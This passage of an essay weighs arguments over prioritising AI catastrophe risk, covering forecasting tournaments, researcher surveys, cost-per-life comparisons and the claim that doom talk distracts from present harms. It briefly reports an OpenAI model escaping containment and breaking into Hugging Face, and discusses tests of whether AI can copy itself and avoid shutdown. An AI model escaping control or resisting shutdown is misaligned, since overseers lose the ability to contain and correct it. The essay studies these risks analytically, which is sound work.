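None of these documents sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. This is defensible because engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident from long experience of how pumps and valves fail, and nobody has comparable data for AI. Even ONR doesn't use numerical estimates for attacks on nuclear sites, since an "intelligent adversary" plans around the defences. People who misuse AI also plan around defences, and an AI system that was hiding its aims might too.

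But ONR can still inspect a nuclear site, refuse permission or shut the site down when the operator's safety case is weak, and it expects that case to rest on several independent arguments. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. If a company discloses that it considers a risk "very low", readers can't tell whether it means 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. A risk of 1 in 100 would be 1,000 times the most that ONR tolerates in a year for an accident killing 100 people.

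## The view that a nonzero chance does not settle priorities

A regulator can use a limit on tolerable risk to decide when to refuse permission, but the limit is less useful to a government that has one budget and several dangers above the limit. Many people who accept that the risk from AI isn't zero still deny that this implies anything about what to do first. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid strikes and very large volcanic eruptions also have a nonzero chance of causing immense harm, so having such a chance can't determine which danger should take priority.

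Harford complains that AI companies have drawn attention away from nuclear war, terrorism, financial collapse, climate change and pandemics. "The most dangerous risks are the ones you stop paying attention to," he writes. This fits dangers that people keep small by constant effort, such as accidents with nuclear weapons, but it is an exaggeration as a general claim, since a lack of news coverage doesn't make an asteroid more likely to hit the Earth.

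The expert panel that put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI by 2050 at 2% gave a median of 4.2% for a catastrophe from any cause, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Roughly half of the danger therefore seems to come from other causes. The median expert attributes about 67% of the risk to AI if AI progress is rapid, but only about 30% if it is slow. Someone who accepted all these figures would still not know whether to spend the next million dollars on AI or on pandemics.

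### What a ranking needs

People in the effective altruism movement often compare causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the amount of harm a problem will do, tractability is how readily the problem yields to extra effort, and neglectedness is how little people already spend on it. If the harm is measured in deaths, the three combine as

lives saved per extra dollar = L × e ÷ R

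where L is the number of deaths to expect from the problem, e is the percentage of the problem that disappears when spending rises by 1%, and R is current spending. The probability of a catastrophe affects only L. A problem with a large L can therefore rank below one with a small L if people already spend a lot on it or if extra spending achieves almost nothing.

For AI, the panel's 2% implies an L of at least 16 million, because a tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) says the people who warn of doom have attracted perhaps a billion dollars in funding, so suppose R is $1 billion. Suppose also e is 0.01, a figure Charles Jones tried for the effectiveness of spending and considered low. Extra money would then save one life for every $6,250, which is close to the usual estimate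 of about $5,000 for the best malaria charities.

If people were already spending $25 billion on AI risk, the same calculation would give about $156,000 per life, and fighting malaria would be a far better use of the money, even though AI would be just as dangerous. The answer also changes in proportion to e, which nobody has measured.

Even a high risk from AI might not be a reason to spend the money on AI. Benthall treats risk as a product of the hazard, what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable the exposed thing is. In one popular scenario, someone uses AI to design a virus that kills everyone. The direct hazard is then the virus, and if such a virus is possible, someone may eventually design it without AI. Benthall concludes that anyone who takes the scenario seriously should urgently want stronger public health institutions and laws that deter people from making such viruses, whether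 or not they use AI. Nearly all the money in Shulman and Thornley's package of protective measures was likewise for defences against pandemics.

Benthall's argument is weaker for scenarios in which AI systems themselves take control, because there is no separate hazard to defend against. He would study humanity's vulnerability in these scenarios too, for example by looking at how people could cut off the energy and components that AI agents need.

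### Thirty-one deaths and sixteen million

The panel's forecasts also provide the simplest argument for putting the rare event first. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI will drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage. If such an event killed exactly 50 people, the expected number of deaths would be

0.62 × 50 = 31

For a global catastrophe that killed exactly a tenth of humanity, it would be

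0.02 × 800,000,000 = 16,000,000

The catastrophe is 31 times less likely than the smaller event but accounts for about 500,000 times as many expected deaths.

The smaller event can involve zero deaths, because $100 billion of damage is enough on its own. At $10 million per statistical life, that damage is equivalent to 10,000 deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's automated forecasts use a lower value of $2.2 million per death, which equates $220 billion of damage with 100,000 deaths. The table shows how the comparison changes.

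| Size of the smaller event | Expected deaths, or their equivalent | Chance of catastrophe that would give the same total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths | 31 | 1 in 26 million |
| $100 billion, at $10 million per death | 6,200 | 1 in 130,000 |
| $100 billion, at $2.2 million per death | 28,000 | 1 in 28,000 |

The catastrophe dominates in every row. It would still dominate in every row if the panel's 2% were 100 times too high.

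These are minimum sizes, and many events above the threshold would do much more harm. But the smaller event would have to kill about 26 million people on average to match the catastrophe in expected deaths. The 62% already includes global catastrophes, since they also kill at least 50 people, but removing them would only lower the 31 expected deaths to 30.

The calculation ranks one AI danger above another, but it doesn't rank AI above all other problems. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide. At that rate, they will kill nearly 29 million by the end of 2050, more than the 16 million expected deaths from the catastrophe. The catastrophe's expected toll would exceed the road deaths if it killed at least 1.4 billion people, and would be more than 160 million if it killed everyone. Whichever toll is higher, a government would still have to ask what its next dollar could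 do about each problem. It can reduce road deaths with barriers and speed limits, whose effects engineers have measured many times.

### Harms that a death count leaves out

Many critics would object to the comparison itself, because the harms that concern them most are not deaths. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, lists fraud, sexual images of children, violations of artists' copyright, and deepfakes that undermine democracy. He wants urgent legislation on these. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds data centres and AI weapons. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), points to environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

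Some of these harms can be measured in dollars. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects the annual figure to reach $46 billion by 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Even if losses were $70 billion every year until 2050, they would total about $1.7 trillion. At $10 million per death, that is equivalent to 170,000 deaths, or about 1% of the catastrophe's 16 million. These are only the reported losses of one country, but worldwide losses, including unreported ones, would have to be nearly 100 times as large to match the catastrophe.

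The calculation also leaves out harms that nobody has a good way of converting into deaths. For example, the median expert sees a 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Hundreds of millions of people could lose their freedom as a result.

Adding up deaths also ignores who suffers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes this objection on behalf of poorer countries. It accepts that people shouldn't dismiss existential risk entirely, but questions whether it should come first. It argues that wealthy countries that present this risk as the most important danger are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It gives the example of Kenya, where misinformation was a serious problem before chatbots existed.

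Giving extra weight to harms that fall on the worst off would change the ranking only if the weight were enormous. To outweigh the catastrophe, a death in the smaller event would have to count about 500,000 times as much as a death in the larger one, and even the version based on $100 billion of damage would need a weight of several hundred. A global catastrophe would also kill the poor, who have less food and money in reserve and so might die in greater numbers than the rich.

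Fairness is more persuasive as a reason that doesn't depend on the ranking. If a company's chatbot helps someone commit fraud, the victim may have a claim against the fraudster and perhaps against the company. The possibility of a worse disaster doesn't remove that claim, just as police still investigate burglary even though murder is worse. A government can owe people protection from present harms regardless of the expected number of deaths from future ones. It still has to decide how to divide any money left after meeting those duties.

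### Arguments that would fit any disaster

The comparison with 16 million deaths is only as reliable as the 2% figure. Ball complains that nobody asked how Evan Hubinger arrived at his estimate of more than 10% for human extinction, which seems to Ball "plucked out of thin air". Marcus writes that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how they could kill every last person, and that he has never seen a sophisticated attempt. He considers the scenario in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) the best so far, but finds it unconvincing.

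Marcus's objection applies more to extinction than to the panel's forecast, which is about the death of at least one person in ten. A pandemic or a collapse of food supplies could kill that many and leave billions alive.

James Fodor, a critic of Bostrom's arguments about AI, has the more general worry that Bostrom's appeal to the size of the future seems to hold despite almost any doubt about his other premises. He argues that a large imagined outcome doesn't by itself make the expected value large, and that someone must also show that the outcome is plausible and that the proposed work could affect it.

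Fodor argues that if the size of the outcome were enough to set priorities, the same reasoning would support almost any cause. An environmentalist could say that the Earth might become uninhabitable before people settle other planets. Someone who feared fascism, communism or religious extremism could say that such a regime might trap humanity in permanent decline. Each could claim that humanity's whole future depended on stopping that one danger. Fodor sees this reasoning as a form of Pascal's mugging.

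Choosing the cause with the highest estimate adds a further problem, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose that ten problems will each cause a million deaths in expectation, but that each analyst's estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. There is then a 99.9% chance that at least one estimate will be ten million, so a donor who picks the problem with the highest estimate will almost certainly pick an overestimated one. The error is likely to be largest for speculative risks, where the estimates vary most. A cautious donor should therefore reduce a speculative estimate before comparing it with one based on good data, such as the number of malaria deaths.

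Defenders of AI safety work answer that these stories have different probabilities. People can't act on all of them at once, so they have to compare them, and it is no paradox if the comparison favours one or two. Fodor replies that nobody has shown it would favour AI. His objection is strongest against appeals to a tiny chance of saving trillions of future lives. It is weaker against the panel's 2%, which implies 16 million expected deaths without counting future generations. Anyone who wanted to rank another danger alongside AI would have to defend a probability of a few per cent for that danger too. This may well be possible for nuclear war and pandemics, but it isn't for most imagined disasters.

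### Evidence beyond imagination

The defenders also argue that there are real grounds for concern, because companies are trying to build systems that surpass humans and researchers who know those systems well are alarmed. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". When CNN asked Jacob Coxon how AI could cause human extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI model that escaped and broke into Hugging Face.

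Ball thinks a journalist should have asked whether that was all he had. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who attributes the escape to human mistakes and OpenAI's lack of proper security. The company had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have switched the model off at any time if they had been watching.

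Mitchell's explanation makes the event weaker evidence that AI can defeat people who are trying to contain it, but it is less reassuring about whether people will try hard enough. An AI company made two serious mistakes in one test, and nobody was watching closely enough to stop the model. If later systems are more capable, the same carelessness could do much more harm. Mitchell and Coxon could agree on the facts and on a rule requiring better containment, though Mitchell would see the rule as ordinary corporate responsibility and Coxon would see it as protection against extinction.

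Ball argues that describing the event as a model that had "gone rogue" moved the blame from the company to the machine. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he says the real reply to the warnings is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". In his view, the industry has persuaded people that technical progress is almost a law of nature and that only its own experts can understand the danger, which leads the public to ask how likely the disaster is. He would rather people asked what companies are choosing to build and who is responsible for the results.

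He is right that a probability of catastrophe can hide those choices. A forecast of 2% includes guesses about how companies and governments will behave, and it might be far lower if they behaved better. But questioning the industry's framing doesn't show that the risk is small. If companies are careless and unaccountable, that is a reason to expect more accidents of every size.

### How much people spend on it

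The priority objection is weaker if AI safety takes only a small share of the world's resources, as defenders say it does. Marcus calls the funding "truly massive", but his figure of about a billion dollars is for all the money raised so far, and it equals about 0.003% of one year's American GDP. Investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI in 2023 alone, according to figures in Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Any total for safety funding depends on what is counted as safety research, since companies do some of it because unreliable products don't sell.

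Fodor makes a similar distinction. He thinks AI safety gets too much attention within effective altruism but deserves more from society as a whole. These views are consistent because a small community can devote too much of its money to a cause that everyone else neglects. The question "Is AI risk a priority?" therefore has no single answer. A foundation that already gives half its budget to AI safety could have good reasons to give less, while a health ministry that gives nothing could have good reasons to give more, even if both face the same risk.

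Low spending is a reason to spend more only if the money would achieve something. Marcus says that none of the safety work these funders supported has produced a demonstrated and implemented solution to the core problem, and that their warnings have helped AI companies attract investment. If he is right on both counts, more funding of the same kind could do more harm than good, however neglected the problem is.

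His second claim needs better evidence. Investment did grow along with talk of doom, but Swoboda and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success caused both. Investors saw a product that hundreds of millions of people might use, and other people worried about where the technology was heading. Showing that the warnings themselves attracted money would require separating their effect from that of the products, which neither side has done.

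### Whether warnings crowd out other concerns

The dispute over present harms depends on another causal claim, that talk of extinction distracts people from those harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies to a 2023 editorial in which the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". A committee of Britain's House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers, but added that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. Ball cites Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy, who says claims of existential threats may obscure real dangers, intentionally or not.

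Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026, thinks companies do benefit from it. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says they market faulty and unreliable systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to regulate themselves so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

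Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into steps. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on existential risk. According to the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, turns public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems, and these effects draw attention away from present harms. Each step could fail. For example, executives in the tobacco and energy industries also had great influence over policy, but they got it through money and power, and they usually played risks down. Frightening the public would also be a dangerous way to avoid regulation, since frightened people tend to want more of it.

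That last point is weaker than it looks. A company might welcome rules about hypothetical future systems in place of rules about the product it sells now. Finding out whether this happens requires looking at what people do after hearing the warnings.

### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on members of the public. They registered their hypotheses before collecting data, then ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. No participant took part in more than one experiment.

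They assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI could cause each one, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

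The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. But people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Reading about extinction didn't reduce the ratings for immediate harms. In the first study, it raised the rating of AI's capability to cause them by 0.18 points.

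One result pointed the other way. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third study instead found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Its p-value implies that the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as the second study's is unlikely. However, the third study included no Britons, so it can't show whether the earlier result was real for them.

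*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as refuting the distraction claim. It also notes that Hoes described the existential scenarios on social media as "sci-fi doom", so any bias she had probably ran against the result. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

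The experiments measured worry, and people can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another. A participant could give both kinds of risk the highest rating, but a legislature has limited days to debate bills, and a foundation can't grant the same money to two organisations. The participants also read five headlines in one sitting, whereas critics are concerned about years of coverage. Newspapers, officials and funders could spend less time on bias even if everyone's concern about it stayed the same.

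### Budgets and laws

The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar judgement. It says the experiments count against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which individuals become distracted, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

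The evidence on laws is more limited, but it gives little support to the claim that concern about existential risk strongly distracts from AI's current problems. Swoboda and colleagues point to California in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Internet searches about AI ethics held steady or grew as existential risk became more prominent, and organisations working on AI ethics continued to attract funding.

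None of this shows what would have happened without the warnings. California might have passed more laws on bias, or fewer if politicians had taken less interest in AI. The examples also date from 2023 and 2024, before the much louder debate of September 2026. A better test would compare the hours legislators spent on each subject, or the grants the same funders made, before and after a sudden rise in warnings about extinction.

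The two concerns compete less when one measure helps with both. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI already does to society and politics can make other existential risks worse. For example, if false information weakens trust in public health agencies, a country will respond worse to an engineered pandemic. Rules on secure testing would also have been useful in the OpenAI case, whether one thinks the company was at fault or the model itself is dangerous.

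Other measures do compete for resources. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and abusive language from training data, which may protect people from discrimination but do almost nothing to stop a capable system from escaping control. If an agency has only ten engineers who can inspect AI models, checking for bias leaves them less time to test containment.

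## How far forecasts of AI catastrophe can be trusted

An agency that must divide its engineers between work on bias and work on containment needs some idea of how likely a serious loss of control is. Narayanan and Kapoor think no published estimate is good enough to guide that decision. But since 2022, researchers have learned a fair amount about the people who make these estimates, what changes their answers, and how well they forecast events that have since happened.

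### The 2022 tournament

People get better at forecasting by finding out when they were wrong, which takes decades if the question is about 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) cited slow feedback as one reason forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better forecasts through its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, and the rest were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute, participants revised their forecasts over four stages as they argued in teams. For dates after 2030, the institute rewarded them for correctly predicting the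 other participants' answers. It also gave prizes for good written arguments.

The table gives the median forecasts for AI by 2100. The threshold for a global catastrophe was again 10% of humanity, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The last two rows show the 20% of each group who best predicted other people's forecasts.

| Forecasters | Global catastrophe from AI | Extinction from AI |
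|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts who best predicted others (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |
| Superforecasters who best predicted others (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. People who were good at predicting opinions gave lower probabilities, and these deserve more weight if such people are also better at predicting events. But five experts is a very small sample. Superforecasters also did better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting one another, and Hadshar suggests this could be because they are a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

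The two groups agreed more about where money should go. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks, both gave AI the largest share.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They would find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as probability theory requires. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, and do so more freely when they are unlikely to face an embarrassing score soon. Participants who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried the others would be.

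Extreme forecasts for distant dates are weak evidence of error, since someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s should forecast a high risk by 2100 but a low risk by 2024. Misjudging other people's opinions is a clearer mistake, but it doesn't show that a forecaster is wrong about AI.

In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants gave more mundane explanations. One recalls that most people's notes seemed hastily written, and that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten what he was arguing. Another wanted to set up calls. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may not be typical of their fields. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between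 the groups therefore partly reflects differences between two communities, not just differences in knowledge.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

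The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. The Forecasting Research Institute found that each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap.

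The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Disagreement about how capable AI will become therefore doesn't explain why their estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of about 170. They disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond humans in everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

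Much of the disagreement is about timing. Asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. The sceptics' 0.12% is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because many of them doubted only that a catastrophe would happen this century. However, the thousand-year question also counted severe falls in population or well-being that stop short of extinction, so the groups' answers may have been closer partly because the definition was wider.

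The two sides also began from different reference classes. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group reasoned from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. No experiment on current AI systems can show which comparison is right.

The institute asked participants to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in a podcast episode (Rodriguez and Harris's *#200*, 2024) that the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. To be consistent,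 they would have to lower their estimate if it didn't happen, but only to about 0.09%. A sceptic therefore expected the answer to change their estimate very little, even though a positive result would multiply it by ten.

The institute calculated that answering one of the best questions would, on average, close about 1.2 points (5%) of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents. The OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of real demonstration that sceptics said they would take seriously. But it does not meet METR's test because, according to Melanie Mitchell, the engineers could have switched the model off at any time.

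### Forecasts that have come due

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
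|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Giving a low probability to something that then happens isn't necessarily an error. Doing so four times looks more like an error, but it may be a single error, because one wrong assumption about how fast language models would improve could explain all four rows.

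The experts were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters, but the other results give little reason to think they were also right to be more worried about it. Experts overestimated progress in climate technology by more than superforecasters did. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts were in their own fields. The institute also found no meaningful correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

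Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. A rule that predicts no change does well on rare disasters until one happens, so its success doesn't show that an AI catastrophe is unlikely. The median forecast, however, was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to trust a panel's median over any one person's forecast, at least for questions of this kind.

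People who think about AI full-time have sometimes judged its progress well. In the survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was mostly right on five benchmarks related to AI research. Three-quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Superforecasters seem to have adjusted their expectations too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

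Accurate benchmark forecasts show that someone understands how fast the technology is advancing. Forecasting catastrophe also requires judgements about what goals AI systems will pursue, whether people will notice the danger in time, and how governments and rival companies will behave. The two groups in the 2023 collaboration agreed about powerful AI but little else, which shows how much those judgements matter.

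Errors in forecasting when advanced AI will arrive should still cause some error in forecasts of extinction. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AI that can cheaply replace human labour) had arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who replied, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and among the AI experts it rose from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who now thinks AI is arriving faster than expected should therefore be more worried than in 2022, but the group's median estimate would still put the risk at only about 1%. These figures may overstate the increase, because the follow-up question counted extinction from any cause.

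AI models that make forecasts have the same limitation. In 2026 the best of them matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, which tests models and people on events that haven't happened yet. But a model that has learned to forecast elections and share prices has had no more practice forecasting human extinction than people have.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Superforecasters and people in effective altruism are small groups, so many writers prefer to cite surveys of ordinary AI researchers. In the best-known survey, AI Impacts asked in 2023 for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to its *FAQ* on methods, AI Impacts used four wordings of the question, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other.

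Because this question includes the phrase "or similarly", someone who thinks that AI might take permanent control but leave everyone alive should answer yes to it and no to the tournament's question about extinction. The two medians, 5% and 3%, therefore measure different things, even though they are close.

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its survey took part. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the respondents put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% or more. Among everyone invited, the share who hold that view could be anywhere from about 7.5%, if none of the nonrespondents do, to about 92.5%, if all of them do. The real figure is probably nowhere near either limit, but the replies alone are not enough to determine it.

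Critics quoted by the magazine think the questions encourage people to see AI as an existential threat, and the well-known computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part. AI Impacts got similar results from four wordings, but all four mention extinction or something like it, so they can't show what researchers would say if nobody had raised the subject.

According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and concluded that existential threat was not their main worry. AI Impacts puts the response rate at 4%, which implies that the team invited about 100,000 researchers. The large majority who didn't respond may hold different views.

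The two surveys can both be right, because a researcher may give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. But neither survey is a good measure of carefully formed credences, since people answer the open question with what comes to mind first, and the closed question asks for the probability of something they may never have considered.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey, published in November 2026, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This policy view doesn't translate into a probability of catastrophe. One person might want a slowdown because of a 1% risk of extinction, another because of job losses, and a third might put the risk at 10% and still oppose a slowdown for fear that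 a less careful country would take the lead.

AI models give estimates similar to the researchers'. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment that asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 question, five times each. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates but widened their uncertainty, mostly towards higher risk. These are not 241 independent forecasts, because developers train their models on much of the same text, which probably includes the surveys of researchers and the arguments about them.

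### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

The form of a question can affect the answer far more than its wording does. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%, or 1 in 20. When it asked for the answer as "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million. The first answer is about 750,000 times the second, a far bigger gap than the one between the sceptics and the concerned group in 2023.

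One explanation is that percentages bring to mind numbers between 1 and 99, like the chance that a party wins an election, while odds bring to mind lotteries. Someone who only wants to say "possible but extremely unlikely" might write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 10 million when asked for odds, without really believing either figure. A reader who commented on the results suspected that the examples printed with the question mattered more than the format, because many of them were very unlikely events. He suggested a new experiment that would use common events as examples for odds and rare events for percentages.

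An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought that the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows how much less. If asking for odds had lowered the superforecasters' answers only a thousandfold, far less than it lowered the public's, their 0.38% for extinction from AI would have been about 1 in 260,000.

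Karger says that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of low-probability events from people, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. This problem comes close to invalidating the public's answers. When a politician quotes a survey in which ordinary people put the chance of extinction at 5%, that figure reflects the format of the question as much as what people believe. Nobody yet knows how serious the problem is for experts and superforecasters, but researchers could investigate at little expense by asking the same people the same question in both forms, some weeks apart. If a person's two answers differed by a factor of 1,000, that would be a reason to put little trust in either.

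### Multiplying the steps

Forecasters who distrust a single gut feeling often break a catastrophe into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their own situation. Hadshar lists the probabilities he gave to four steps, all by 2070:

- it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%);
- people have strong incentives to build and use them (80%);
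- it is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%);
- some of the systems in use seek power with very large effects, such as more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).

Multiplying these gives about 14%. Carlsmith's estimate for an existential catastrophe, which requires matters to get worse still, was 5%.

When a forecast multiplies the probabilities of four steps, each probability should assume that the earlier steps have already happened, which is easy to forget. Someone who doubts that powerful AI is possible should lower only the first probability. If the same doubt also lowers the other three, it is counted four times and the final estimate is too low.

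Small errors also accumulate. Raising each of Carlsmith's four figures by ten percentage points would make the product 25%, and lowering each by ten would make it 6%. Few people could confidently claim to know any of these figures to within ten points.

Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne turn the method round. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive, and name four main ways:

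- technical plateau, in which the science is too hard and AI never becomes extremely powerful;
- cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research;
- alignment, in which extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity;
- oversight, in which people can reliably detect and disable any system that does want to destroy humanity.

They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese laid on top of one another. Disaster gets through only if it finds a hole in every slice. If s₁ to s₄ are the chances that each protection works, given that the ones before it have failed, then

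P(doom) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)

Someone who gives each protection a 50% chance of working gets about a 6% chance that they all fail. At 75% each, the result is 0.4%, almost the same as the superforecasters' median for extinction. At 90% each, it is 1 in 10,000.

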